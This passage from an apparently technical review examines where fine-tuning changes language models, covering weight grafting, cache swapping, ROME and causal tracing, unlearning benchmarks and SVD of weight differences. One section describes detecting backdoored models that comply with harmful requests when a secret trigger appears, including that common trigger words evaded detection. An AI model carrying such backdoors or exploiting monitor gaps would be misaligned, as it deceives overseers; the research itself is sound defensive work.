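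They also draw a comparison with BitFit, a method that trains only the bias terms (the constants added in each layer) and freezes the rest. Biases are 0.1% of the parameters, and training them alone gave 87.8% on the question-answering task, almost as good as training everything. Yet when the whole model had been free to change, keeping only the changes to its biases did not preserve the skill well. Showing that a network can learn a skill by changing certain parameters is therefore poor evidence that it learned the skill there when all of them were trained.

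There is better evidence that the regions are specific to their tasks. Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on eight tasks at once and searched for a region for each. The regions overlapped little, and grafting one of them helped mainly with its own task and a few similar ones. Combining the regions of several tasks recovered around 70% of the gains on those tasks. But these results don't show that a region is necessary for its task. One test would be to reset only the selected parameters in the fine-tuned model to their pretrained values. Another would be to repeat the search with those parameters excluded. If a second region worked as well as the first, neither would be the only site of the skill.

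### Swapping weights from one token to the next

Grafting uses the same selection of weights throughout a text, but a change may matter only at some tokens. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, another version of their study of invented film casts, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) describe a way to test this called dynamic weight grafting, which can switch weights between tokens. This is possible because every attention layer computes a key and a value for each token, two lists of numbers that later tokens use to draw information from that token. A program can therefore process a token with one set of weights, store its keys and values, and then load different weights for the next token.

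Using the new weights at both the first actor's name and the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the new knowledge, but either position alone can restore some of it. In Gemma, new weights at the last token alone put the right actor among the five most likely continuations in 53% of cases, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. In GPT-2 XL, new weights at the actor's name alone did so in 28% of cases. Nief and colleagues call the first route recall, in which the model retrieves the co-star just before answering. They call the second enrichment, in which the model adds the information while processing the name, and the original weights can then use it to produce the answer.

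Models differ in how much they need each route. Restoring the old weights at only the last token reduced accuracy to almost zero in three of the models but reduced it much less in GPT-2 XL. The same two places also mattered when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about recent films, although each had a weaker effect by itself.

Language models that learn "A starred with B" often fail to learn "B starred with A". Nief and colleagues used this failure to find out which matrices are responsible for recall. They trained two further models, one that saw each pair of actors in one order only and one that saw both orders. The first model learned the form of the task but not the answers in the other direction. They then copied weights from the second model into the first, at the last token only. In Gemma and Llama, the attention output matrices and MLPs of the last quarter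 of the layers recovered most of the missing performance. Leaving out the output matrices reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. This experiment comes closer than the others to identifying the relevant changes, because both models had already learned what kind of answer to give, but the selection still contains several whole matrices.

The stored record of the prompt that Loos and Eberle copied between models, known as the KV cache, consists of these keys and values. Copying the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt into the original model has the same effect as using the new weights on the prompt and the old weights on the answer. Copying the original model's cache into the fine-tuned model has the same effect as using the old weights on the prompt and the new weights on the answer. The two directions correspond to retention and reversion, applied to stretches of text instead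 of sets of parameters.

They tested 12 behaviours in three models of up to eight billion parameters and found examples of all the extreme cases in the table of toy behaviours. Here θ₁ means using the new weights on the prompt, and θ₂ means using them on the answer. At the standard learning rate, answering in German resembled f = θ₁, because the original model answered in German with the new cache and the fine-tuned model stopped doing so with the old one. Extracting information into a structured record resembled f = θ₂, because the original model never did it with the new cache. When the copied cache left out the last token of the prompt, some harmful behaviour needed the new weights in both places, as in f = θ₁θ₂. Step-by-step reasoning in Llama resembled f = min(1, θ₁ + θ₂), but this is a weak example because the original Llama already reasoned this way fairly often.

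Habits of response and dispositions such as flattery mostly depended on how the model had processed the prompt. New skills, such as converting Georgian spelling into pronunciation, depended more on the weights used during the answer. This fits the idea that fine-tuning pushes the model towards something it can already do, which would be enough for a habit but not a new skill.

But the learning rate can change the result for the same behaviour. With the old cache, the German-speaking model gave no German answers at learning rates up to 0.00001, but it answered in German 64% of the time at 0.0001 and 86% at 0.0002. The new cache still produced German in the original model, so stronger training had turned f = θ₁ into something closer to min(1, θ₁ + θ₂). When Loos and Eberle trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the new cache from the highest learning rate produced German in the original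 model only 21% of the time, and the behaviour arose mostly during the answer.

The film-cast experiments gave a similar result. When Nief and colleagues trained Gemma with a lower learning rate, using the new weights at only one of the two places worked less well. They also changed other settings and added training data, so the learning rate may not fully explain the difference. Still, both studies suggest that stronger training gives a model more than one way to produce the same behaviour. If so, a behaviour that looks local after light fine-tuning may look redundant after heavy fine-tuning on the same examples.

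The cache experiments also suggest a version of the freezing test. The few tokens that carried much of the effect were often identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle describe a study in which Zhao and colleagues used a training penalty to keep the keys and values at such tokens close to those of the original model. Harmful behaviour from narrow training then spread less to other topics. Because the penalty constrains activations rather than weights, this result supports a claim about where in the text the learning takes effect, but not about which weights produce it.

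### When the rest of the network makes up for a loss

Reversion can also understate a part's role because the rest of the network can compensate for its absence. Restoring the weights in one layer changes the inputs to later layers, which can alter what those layers do. Liao and colleagues mention two examples from research on language models: backup heads, which take over when researchers disable other attention heads, and the "Hydra effect", in which later layers partly repair the damage from removing an earlier one.

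This differs from having two parts that always contribute. Suppose an early part contributes a = θ₁, and a later part fills in whatever is missing:

b = θ₂ × max(0, 1 − a), with f = a + b.

In the trained network, both parameters are 1, so a = 1 and b = 0, and the early part produces all of the behaviour. If we revert θ₁, a falls to 0, b rises to 1, and f stays at 1. Reverting θ₂ also leaves f at 1, so either change alone is enough for the full behaviour. The results for min(1, θ₁ + θ₂) are exactly the same. Reversion therefore gives the early part no credit for the behaviour it produces, and retention gives full credit to the later part, which contributes nothing in normal use.

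To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at the activations. If we record b in the intact network and hold it at that value, 0, while reverting θ₁, f falls to 0, which reveals the early part's contribution. With min(1, θ₁ + θ₂), f stays at 1 when we hold the second contribution at its normal value of 1. Reverting weights while holding activations fixed separates what a part does in the trained network from what the network could do without it.

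In the chart-reading model, the directions with financial meanings in the attention output matrices evidently mattered much more when the MLP changes were absent. When Liao and colleagues removed these directions from the fully fine-tuned model, accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, or about 3% of the gain. In a model that had kept the VO changes but lost the MLP changes, a similar procedure reduced the recovery by 37 percentage points more than removing random directions did. Either overlapping contributions or an active response could explain the difference. The procedure also removed some of what the original weights had contributed along those directions, so the drop in performance does not measure the effect of fine-tuning alone.

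The rest of the network can also make a part seem more important than it is. Training adjusts all the weights together, so restoring some of them to their original values can give the others inputs unlike any they received during training. Loos and Eberle saw something similar when they trained models to turn requests into structured commands and then supplied the original model's cache for both prompt and answer. The score fell sharply, but partly because of a general breakdown, with between 17% and 41% of the outputs repeating endlessly. A large drop in score after restoring a part's original weights is therefore better evidence of that part's role when the altered network still handles unrelated tasks, and when restoring an equal number of random weights in the same layers does much less harm.

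## Does a successful edit show where knowledge is stored?

Reversion and retention require a copy of the network from before it learned the behaviour. Researchers rarely have one for a fact such as the location of the Space Needle, because the model learned it at some unknown point while training on a huge amount of text. Instead, they have often looked for a part of the finished network that seems responsible for the fact, edited that part, and checked whether the model's answer changes. If the answer changes to Paris, for example, they conclude that the edited part held the fact.

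Reverting parameters can only restore their old values, whereas an edit can set them to any values that produce the desired answer. Concluding that a fact is stored where the edit was made therefore assumes that the edit would have failed in a part of the network that did not hold the fact. Several studies since 2023 have tested this assumption and found evidence against it.

### Causal tracing and ROME

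The best-known example of the argument comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method for finding a fact, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the first run, the researcher stores all the activations. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent the words "Space Needle", which hides the subject from the rest of the network. The third run keeps the noise but copies one of the stored activations back into its place. The tracing effect of that activation is

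P(Seattle | noise, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring an activation brings back much of this probability, that activation must carry information about the answer. Researchers restore several neighbouring layers together, typically five or ten, so this locates the information only approximately.

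Meng and colleagues found the decisive activations in the middle-layer MLPs, when the model processes the subject's tokens. They inferred that these MLPs recall the fact, and tested this by editing the MLPs' weights with ROME (rank-one model editing).

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, W₂, as a lookup table. The activations of the MLP's units form a key k, and the matrix turns this key into an output, W₂k. An edit takes three steps:

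1. Find the key. Run the model on several texts that contain the subject, and average the units' activations at the subject's last token. Call the result k\*.
2. Find the new output. Leave the weights alone and use gradient descent to search for a vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token.
3. Change the matrix so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible:

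W₂′ = W₂ + (v\* − W₂k\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Here C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by k\* gives W₂′k\* = v\*, as intended. For any other key k, the output shifts by (v\* − W₂k\*) times (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), which is small if k has little in common with k\*. The edit is a rank-one change, like the one in the four-weight example. If C is the identity matrix and we require that unit to output 2 for k₂, the formula gives 2k₂, the same change that gradient descent made.

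The formula uses no information about where the old answer came from. It can change the MLP of any layer where step 2 finds an output that leads to the new answer. Suppose two layers add their contributions to the residual stream, and a positive total produces "Seattle" while a negative total produces "Paris". The first layer contributes 3 and the second contributes 0. Editing the second layer to contribute −6 brings the total to −3. The edit succeeds, even though the second layer held nothing about the Space Needle and the first still contributes 3 towards "Seattle".

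### Does tracing predict where edits work?

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing results with edit success after averaging both over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them for each fact separately. If an edit works because it changes the place where the fact is stored, then editing a layer should work better for facts that tracing places in that layer than for facts it places elsewhere.

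They used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. The measure of success was the rewrite score,

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

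At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts that tracing placed there were very slightly harder to rewrite there. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across nine layers, layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variation in scores must therefore come from the contrast between the last layer and the rest, leaving little for tracing results to explain. The high scores themselves are a bigger problem, because if an editor can rewrite nearly any fact from nearly any layer, a successful rewrite is almost no evidence of which layer held the fact. Hase and colleagues also report that their result held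 for other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and for other measures of success, models and datasets.

A variant of editing called Fact Forcing was designed to be closer to tracing. Tracing looks for what restores a correct answer when noise hides the subject, while editing normally replaces a correct answer with a false one. In Fact Forcing, the editor also works with the noisy subject and trains the weights to give the correct answer. Tracing predicted success somewhat better here than for ordinary editing, but ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

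Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Their results are consistent with tracing correctly finding where information about the answer appears in the activations, while edits succeed for unrelated reasons. They are also consistent with tracing revealing little about where knowledge is stored. In either case, the success of ROME cannot confirm what tracing found.

### Truthful answers from random attention heads

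A successful edit can mislead about where knowledge is stored even when it passes a control test, meaning that editing the suspected part works and editing random parts of the same size does not. Wang and Veitch (2025) describe such a case in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*

Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. They used 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, each with true and false answers. To find where the model represents truth, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the output of each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. They then selected the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose probes were most accurate.

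The standard intervention, developed earlier by other researchers, adds a fixed vector to the output of each selected head while the model generates text. The vector points from the head's average output for false answers towards its average output for true ones. Wang and Veitch scored the resulting answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, because a model could score well on truthfulness alone by giving noncommittal answers. Intervening on the 16 selected heads produced far better scores than intervening on 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

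However, the probe and the added vector both come from the same activations. In a head where true and false answers look alike, the probe is inaccurate *and* the vector is mostly noise. The random heads might therefore have failed because the intervention suited them badly, not because they had no influence on truthfulness. To find out, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit available at each location. They changed the residual stream after a layer's attention from r to

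r + (a·o) W b,

where o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer and W is the attention output matrix. Training set the vectors a and b so as to favour true answers over false ones, with b restricted to be zero except for the chosen heads.

With these optimized edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training the attention output matrices throughout the model. The same random sets that had failed under the standard intervention often did just as well, so the selected heads' success is weak evidence that truthfulness resides in them. Wang and Veitch then tried editing single heads. Five of the 24 they chose at random matched the performance of tuning the whole model, and none of the five had a particularly accurate probe.

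We can put a rough number on how weak the evidence from a successful edit is. By Bayes' rule, success multiplies the odds that a location stores the behaviour by

P(edit works | stored here) / P(edit works | stored elsewhere).

The numerator of this fraction is at most 1. If about 5 in 24 arbitrary heads work, the denominator is about 0.21, so a successful single-head edit multiplies the odds by at most 4.8. A head that started as one candidate among 1,024 would still be very unlikely to be the right one. For sets of 16 heads, where random choices often succeed, the factor is closer to 1. At a rate of 5 in 24, roughly 200 heads in the model would work, although with only 24 tested, the number could plausibly be between about 70 and 430.

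The single-head result is a little less extreme than it sounds, because the restriction applies to b, which determines what the edit writes, but not to a, which determines what it responds to. An edit that writes through one head can therefore still use information from all 32 heads in its layer. The result still counts against the claim of a unique location, since each of the five heads had the same advantage as any head that a probe might have selected.

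Given this result, we cannot conclude from a successful edit that a behaviour is stored only where the edit was made. Truthfulness could still have a particular location. Many heads may hold it, or a few may hold it while many others can influence it, and edits of this kind cannot distinguish these cases. The probes remain good evidence that some heads carry more information than others about whether an answer is true. Wang and Veitch found that the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model assigns to given answers rather than what it writes. The result gives little reason to doubt reversion, which involves no optimization, but it is relevant to grafting, where the search has a similar freedom.

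### Planting information in known places

In all these studies, nobody knows where the model really stores the fact or trait. Some researchers have therefore planted information in weights they chose, so that they can check an answer against the known location.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained only the outgoing weights of a random 1% or 0.1% of the MLP units until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested whether five localization methods could identify those units from the finished model alone.

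All five did much better than chance. The best, Hard Concrete, learns a mask that switches off as many units as possible while the model can still reproduce the sentence. When 0.1% of the units held the information and the method could select 0.5%, it found over 80% of the right ones in three of the four models. Integrated gradients and a method that switches off units one at a time did clearly worse. Chang and colleagues think the mask does better because many units are evaluated together. This fits the fact that single-weight scores have difficulty with weights that work jointly.

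They also tested the methods on text that models had memorized in ordinary training, such as poems, software licences and postal addresses. No one knows the right units for these texts, so they switched off the units that each method named and measured how much of the text the model could still reproduce. They chose this crude intervention because it gives an experimenter little freedom to create new behaviour, and is therefore unlikely to erase a text unless the units matter for that text.

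In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of units that Hard Concrete identified lowered accuracy on the target text by 57.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for random units. The identified units were therefore important, but they were not specific to one text, because accuracy on the other memorized texts also fell, by 14.7 points on average. Switching off the units identified by integrated gradients lowered accuracy less on the other texts (4.9 points), but also less on the target (32.3 points). The texts affected together were often related. In GPT2-XL, removing the units for one address lowered accuracy on other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another in the same way. Either the method failed to separate these texts or the model uses shared units for them, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

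Researchers can also plant information in a model to test whether a successful edit changes the weights that hold it. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a test for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. The team released two models in July 2026, with one billion and seven billion parameters. Both had memorized the personal details of invented people.

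They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and assigned each group a random, non-overlapping 5% of the eligible weights. When a training passage was about someone in a group, they set the gradient to zero for all weights outside that group's 5%. Ordinary text, mixed in to preserve the models' general abilities, updated all the weights. Three groups then served as data to forget and the other three as data to keep.

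The test scores each weight by the size and direction of its change during unlearning. Localization precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the groups to be forgotten has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A method that ignores location gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the most favourable result for each method.

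They tested AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME; MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose the parts to change; and SimNPO, which trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely. They also built an "oracle" that was given the right weights and could change only those. Its simple objective raises the loss on the data to forget and lowers it on the data to keep. The table gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The last two columns show the share of answer tokens that the model still reproduced.

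| Method | Localization precision | Data to forget | Data to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

Across both models and four kinds of personal detail, the three existing methods had precisions between 0.500 and 0.516. SimNPO removed most of the unwanted answers, but it changed the weights that had learned the information barely more than the other weights. This is the clearest counterexample to the argument from editing, because here we know which weights those are.

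Supplying the true location seemed to help in other ways. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, whereas the oracle never lowered them by more than 1.5. Boglioni and colleagues also retrained the models briefly on other personal data and then questioned them about the forgotten people 200 times. For email addresses, the oracle's model leaked the fewest profiles, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked many. However, SimNPO removed phone numbers more completely than the oracle in both models, and it resisted the retraining as well as the oracle did for phone and driver's licence numbers.

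The oracle's precision of about 0.91 follows from its design, because it could change only the right weights. Its other advantages over SimNPO are harder to attribute, because the two methods differed in their objectives and in how many weights they could change, as well as in whether they knew the location. Running the oracle's objective on the same number of randomly chosen weights would help separate these effects, but Boglioni and colleagues do not report this control.

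### Does the true location help?

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran that kind of control in two models, with eight billion and seven billion parameters. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and set aside a tenth for the models to forget later. They first trained all of each model's weights on the other nine tenths. Then they picked 10% of the MLP units at random and trained only those units' outgoing weights on the part to be forgotten. Finally, they applied unlearning either to the same units or to a different random 10%.

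Knowing the true location made no measurable difference. Lee and colleagues tried four unlearning methods in both models and scored the trade-off between forgetting and keeping, with higher scores being better. Average scores were around 0.4 to 0.6, and those for the true and random units never differed by more than 0.007. The true units scored higher in four of the eight comparisons and lower in the other four. A second measure showed no significant differences either. With only five runs per comparison, the experiment could have missed a small benefit but would have detected a large one.

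These methods train only the model's final answers, so they could suppress the information without undoing the change that stored it. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct objective, training the chosen units to make every MLP layer's output match what it was before the model learned the information. The random units did this about as well as the true ones. Reversing a change's effects on a network's internal outputs therefore does not require reversing the change itself.

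The two experiments planted their information differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the oracle's success. Lee and colleagues had trained *all* the weights on the data to keep, so the true units and the random units probably held similar shares of it, and editing either could damage it. In *LACUNA*, the profiles to keep had separate weights, so the oracle had the locations of the unwanted profiles and also avoided the weights that had learned the others. Avoiding those weights may explain much of its success at keeping the right information, but this would be possible in a real model only if ordinary training also kept the two kinds of information apart.

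The studies also measured different things. Lee and colleagues scored what a model could still produce after unlearning, not how easily further training would bring the information back. In the example with two layers, an edit that makes the second layer contribute −6 changes the answer, but "Seattle" can return if anything later weakens that contribution. Correcting the layer that contributes 3 removes the contribution that would bring "Seattle" back. The location of an edit could therefore affect how long it lasts, even if it doesn't affect whether the edit works at first.

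### Are planted locations like natural ones?

How far these experiments apply to ordinary models depends on whether planted information resembles information that a model learns with all its weights free. The two clearly differ in some respects. The experimenters randomly chose which weights would hold the planted information, whereas ordinary training does not choose weights at random. Boglioni and colleagues also found that neither model memorized the profiles usefully when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. At 5%, memorization became reliable enough but was still worse than with unrestricted training, which evidently uses more than 5% of the weights.

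Chang and colleagues' own results support this. Their methods found planted information more easily when it was in 0.1% of the units than when it was in 1%, possibly because it was more concentrated. Switching off a few units in each of many layers erased far more of the texts that the models had memorized in ordinary training than switching off the same number in one layer. So a method that finds concentrated, planted information may do much worse at finding what a model memorized in ordinary training.

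An answer also depends on weights other than the planted ones. After planting the profiles, Boglioni and colleagues tuned the last two layers, which held none of them, to make the models answer questions about people. Damaging those layers would make the email addresses unavailable even though the weights that had learned them were intact. The "true location" in these studies is the set of weights that a piece of data was allowed to change, which is narrower than the set needed to retrieve it.

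The planting experiments are informative about ordinary networks in one respect. Boglioni and colleagues compared weights scattered at random with whole attention heads and MLP units, also chosen at random, and found no significant difference in how well the models memorized the profiles. A network of this kind can apparently store such details in almost any large enough set of its weights. This makes it less likely that ordinary training must store a given fact in a particular place, and may explain why edits work in so many places.

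Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to models trained in the usual way, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store memories very locally. How much this matters depends on what the experiments are used for. One well-understood counterexample, however artificial, is enough to refute the claim that a successful edit reveals where information is stored. But estimating how much a perfect map of a real model would help an editor requires planted information that is spread and shared as information is in real models, and there is good reason to think the planted information in these experiments is not.

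### Edits that last

The best evidence for localization comes from facts that models learned in the ordinary way. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they attribute this to the kind of localization it performs rather than to localization in general. Tracing measures only a component's effect on the final answer, so it may favour components that extract an answer and put it into the required form over those that look up the fact. If an edit changes only the extraction components, the fact is still present in the activations, and a differently worded question may bring it out.

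Guo and colleagues looked for the lookup stage in three models of seven to nine billion parameters. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and selected the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. Such probes would not work for more varied facts, so there they first found the components that write the answer directly and then the MLPs that supply those components. They fine-tuned only the selected MLPs so that the model would give new answers, and compared the results with edits to components chosen by tracing, edits to components chosen at random, and unrestricted edits. The selected, traced and random sets contained equal numbers of parameters.

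Edits to the lookup MLPs held up better when Guo and colleagues changed the questions to multiple-choice. They also lasted better when the team retrained the models on the correct answers to half of the edited facts and tested them on the other half. Probes showed that the models' internal activations had also shifted further towards the new answers. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than editing the whole model, and sometimes did worse.

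The comparison includes random MLPs of equal size, so the advantage does not come only from editing fewer weights or from editing MLPs rather than attention. This is much better evidence than a single successful edit, but it locates a stage of processing that spans several whole layers, not the weights that hold one athlete's sport. An edit to that stage might also last simply because every later component receives the altered information, regardless of which weights supplied the original.

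*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) uses an intervention that leaves little room for optimization. The benchmark covers hundreds of "concept vectors", which are sets of weights in two models that each appear to encode a concrete concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly altered these vectors and mostly suppressed their use, whereas directly disabling the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. Like switching off units, disabling the vectors provides evidence that they matter for the knowledge. The existing methods are another example of changing a model's answers while leaving the likely source of the knowledge nearly untouched.

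How cleanly an edit can remove knowledge should also depend on how much of the network that knowledge shares with everything else the model has learned. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (September 2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, and in every layer reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. For a set share of training, biology articles could update only these reserved parts, and the model had to process some of the other articles with those parts switched off. This share ranged from none of the training to all of it.

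The more of a model's training used this procedure, the more its activations for biology differed from those for other subjects. Wybitul and colleagues then made all six models forget biology and compared the damage to other knowledge at the same level of forgetting. Under two of the three unlearning methods, the damage in the models with the best-separated activations was about a quarter of that in the ordinarily trained model. Under the third, it was smaller by a factor of only 1.3, and the margins of error overlapped.

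None of the unlearning methods received any information about the reserved parts, so the improvement did not come from knowing where to edit. But the training procedure that separated the activations also concentrated biology in particular weights, and Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that it may have changed other properties of the models. The smaller damage could therefore be due to less sharing, more concentrated storage, or both.

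## Can a spread-out change be local in other units?

Searches for the weights behind a fact or a habit may keep falling short because single weights are the wrong unit. In the four-weight example, learning changed every weight, but only along one direction. Similarly, a change that looks scattered across millions of a language model's weights could be compact once we divide the network into better units. Researchers have tried dividing the weight difference into directions, the weight matrices into components, and the activations into features.

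### Directions in the weight difference

The standard way to find directions in a matrix is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The input directions v₁, v₂, … and the output directions u₁, u₂, … all have length 1, and the directions within each set are perpendicular to one another. The numbers σ, called singular values, give the strength of each part and are ordered from largest to smallest.

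A weight difference with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) changes all four weights. It multiplies the input (1, 1) by 4, giving (4, 4), and the input (1, −1) by 2, giving (2, −2), so its singular values are 4 and 2. The first rank-one part has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and the second has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, 16 + 4 = 20, so the first direction accounts for 80% of the squared change.

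In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tested whether the top directions of real weight differences correspond to newly learned behaviours. There is some reason to expect this, since each gradient step on an input x changes a matrix by a column vector times xᵀ. If the same x keeps recurring, the steps add up to a single rank-one change. A phrase that appears in many training examples comes fairly close to repeating the same x.

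From each layer, their method takes the top 20 output directions of the change to the attention output matrix and the top 20 for the second MLP matrix. It runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and records how closely each token's activations align with each direction. It then flags any later text that falls outside the recorded range for any direction, so it needs no examples of the behaviour. If the ranges come from n conversations, a new ordinary one has about a 1 in n chance of going above the range for a given direction and the same chance of going below it, so t directions give a false-alarm rate of at most about 2t/n.

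The main test used models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged 93–100% of the responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary texts. In the ninth, a LoRA model with several triggers, it flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect this was because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when they trained a model with rarer triggers, the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, although the share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%.

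They also tested three models that other researchers had trained to forget certain topics. The method flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of the responses about those topics. In the model with the lowest rate, removing the flagged directions from the activations restored 77% of the original score on hazardous biology and 39% on hazardous computer security. This is better evidence than detection that the directions cause the forgetting, because removing directions that merely accompanied it would not restore the scores.

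These results don't show that each behaviour lies along one direction, because the method monitors more than 1,000 directions in a 32-layer model (it skips the last three layers) and only one of them has to react. In the backdoored model that Zhong and Raghunathan examined most closely, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts ranked twelfth in its matrix.

Using the weight difference helps detect the backdoor in some models, while in others the finished weights are enough. Applying SVD to the difference caught nearly all triggered responses in all five backdoored models tested. Applying it to the finished weights instead caught every triggered response in two of the models but only 7–45% in the other three, even with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

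The directions can also suggest behaviours that nobody was looking for. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model summarise the texts that aligned most and least with each direction in three widely used chat models. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. On 50 new prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen had the most emoji directions and used emoji most often, but the counts for OLMo and Llama did not predict the gap between them.

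*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reports a similar result for CLIP. After CLIP was fine-tuned on photographs of flowers, the top directions in the change in its attention weights matched phrases such as "alpine flowers". Across several datasets, a language model judged most of the directions relevant to the subject of the fine-tuning.

### How concentrated is the change?

If a few directions contained nearly all of a weight difference, we could ignore the rest. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning makes changes of almost full rank, but this doesn't rule out such concentration, because rank is a poor measure of it. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counts the singular values larger than 1% of the largest one. By this count, the change from supervised fine-tuning reached 97% of the maximum rank, while the difference between two untrained,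 randomly initialised copies of the model, which is only noise, reached 99.6%.

Stable rank better separates the fine-tuning change from noise. It is the total squared change divided by the square of the largest singular value, which gives 20/16 = 1.25 for the small matrix above. The fine-tuning change had a stable rank 4.5 times lower than noise, and its top direction held 4.2% of the squared change, 6.6 times as much as in noise. Fine-tuning therefore changes some directions more than others, but about 96% of the squared change lies outside the top one. Only reversion or retention can show whether that remainder affects behaviour.

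SVD can also fail to separate behaviours because it always returns perpendicular directions, and behaviours need not be perpendicular. Suppose the small matrix combines two lessons. One makes the first output respond to inputs like (3, 1), and the other makes the second output respond to inputs like (1, 3). The top singular direction, (1, 1), lies halfway between the two kinds of input and affects both outputs equally. It accounts for 80% of the squared change but corresponds to neither lesson.

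### Adding and subtracting weight differences

Weight arithmetic avoids having to divide the change at all. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and another copy to show its opposite. Subtracting the two sets of weights gives

w = θ₊ − θ₋,

and the steered model has the weights θ₀ + αw. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. If both runs also changed the weights in some common way c, for example by teaching the format of the answers, then θ₊ = θ₀ + c + s and θ₋ = θ₀ + c − s. The subtraction leaves 2s, so c cancels out. The oppositely trained copy thus does the work of a placebo control.

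The method works best when the changes are small enough for the model to respond almost linearly. The trait measure B then changes by about α∇B·w, a sum of contributions from all the weights. Researchers have used the method to raise and lower flattery in language models. They have also compared w with the weight difference from a new training run to check whether that run was changing the model in the same direction.

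In a sense, the trait lies along a single direction, w, but w has as many entries as the model has weights and need not be simple. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which applies weight arithmetic to a 32-billion-parameter model for writing code, examines such a difference in detail. The ten largest singular values in each matrix account for only 10–19% of the squared change, and nearly all of the 64 layers contribute about equally. Weight arithmetic can therefore provide a way to control a behaviour without narrowing down where the behaviour comes from. By contrast, a rank-one adapter can be enough to make a model misbehave across many topics.

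### Components of the weights

SVD factors one matrix at a time, regardless of what the rest of the network does with its output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) instead looks for parts of the weights that the network uses separately. The basic part is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, called a subcomponent because several can belong to one larger component. Unlike singular directions, subcomponents don't have to be perpendicular, and a matrix can have more of them than it has rows or columns.

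The method adjusts the parts to meet several requirements:

- Together they must add up to the original weights. A leftover term makes up any shortfall, and training keeps it small.
- On any given input, as few of them as possible should be necessary.
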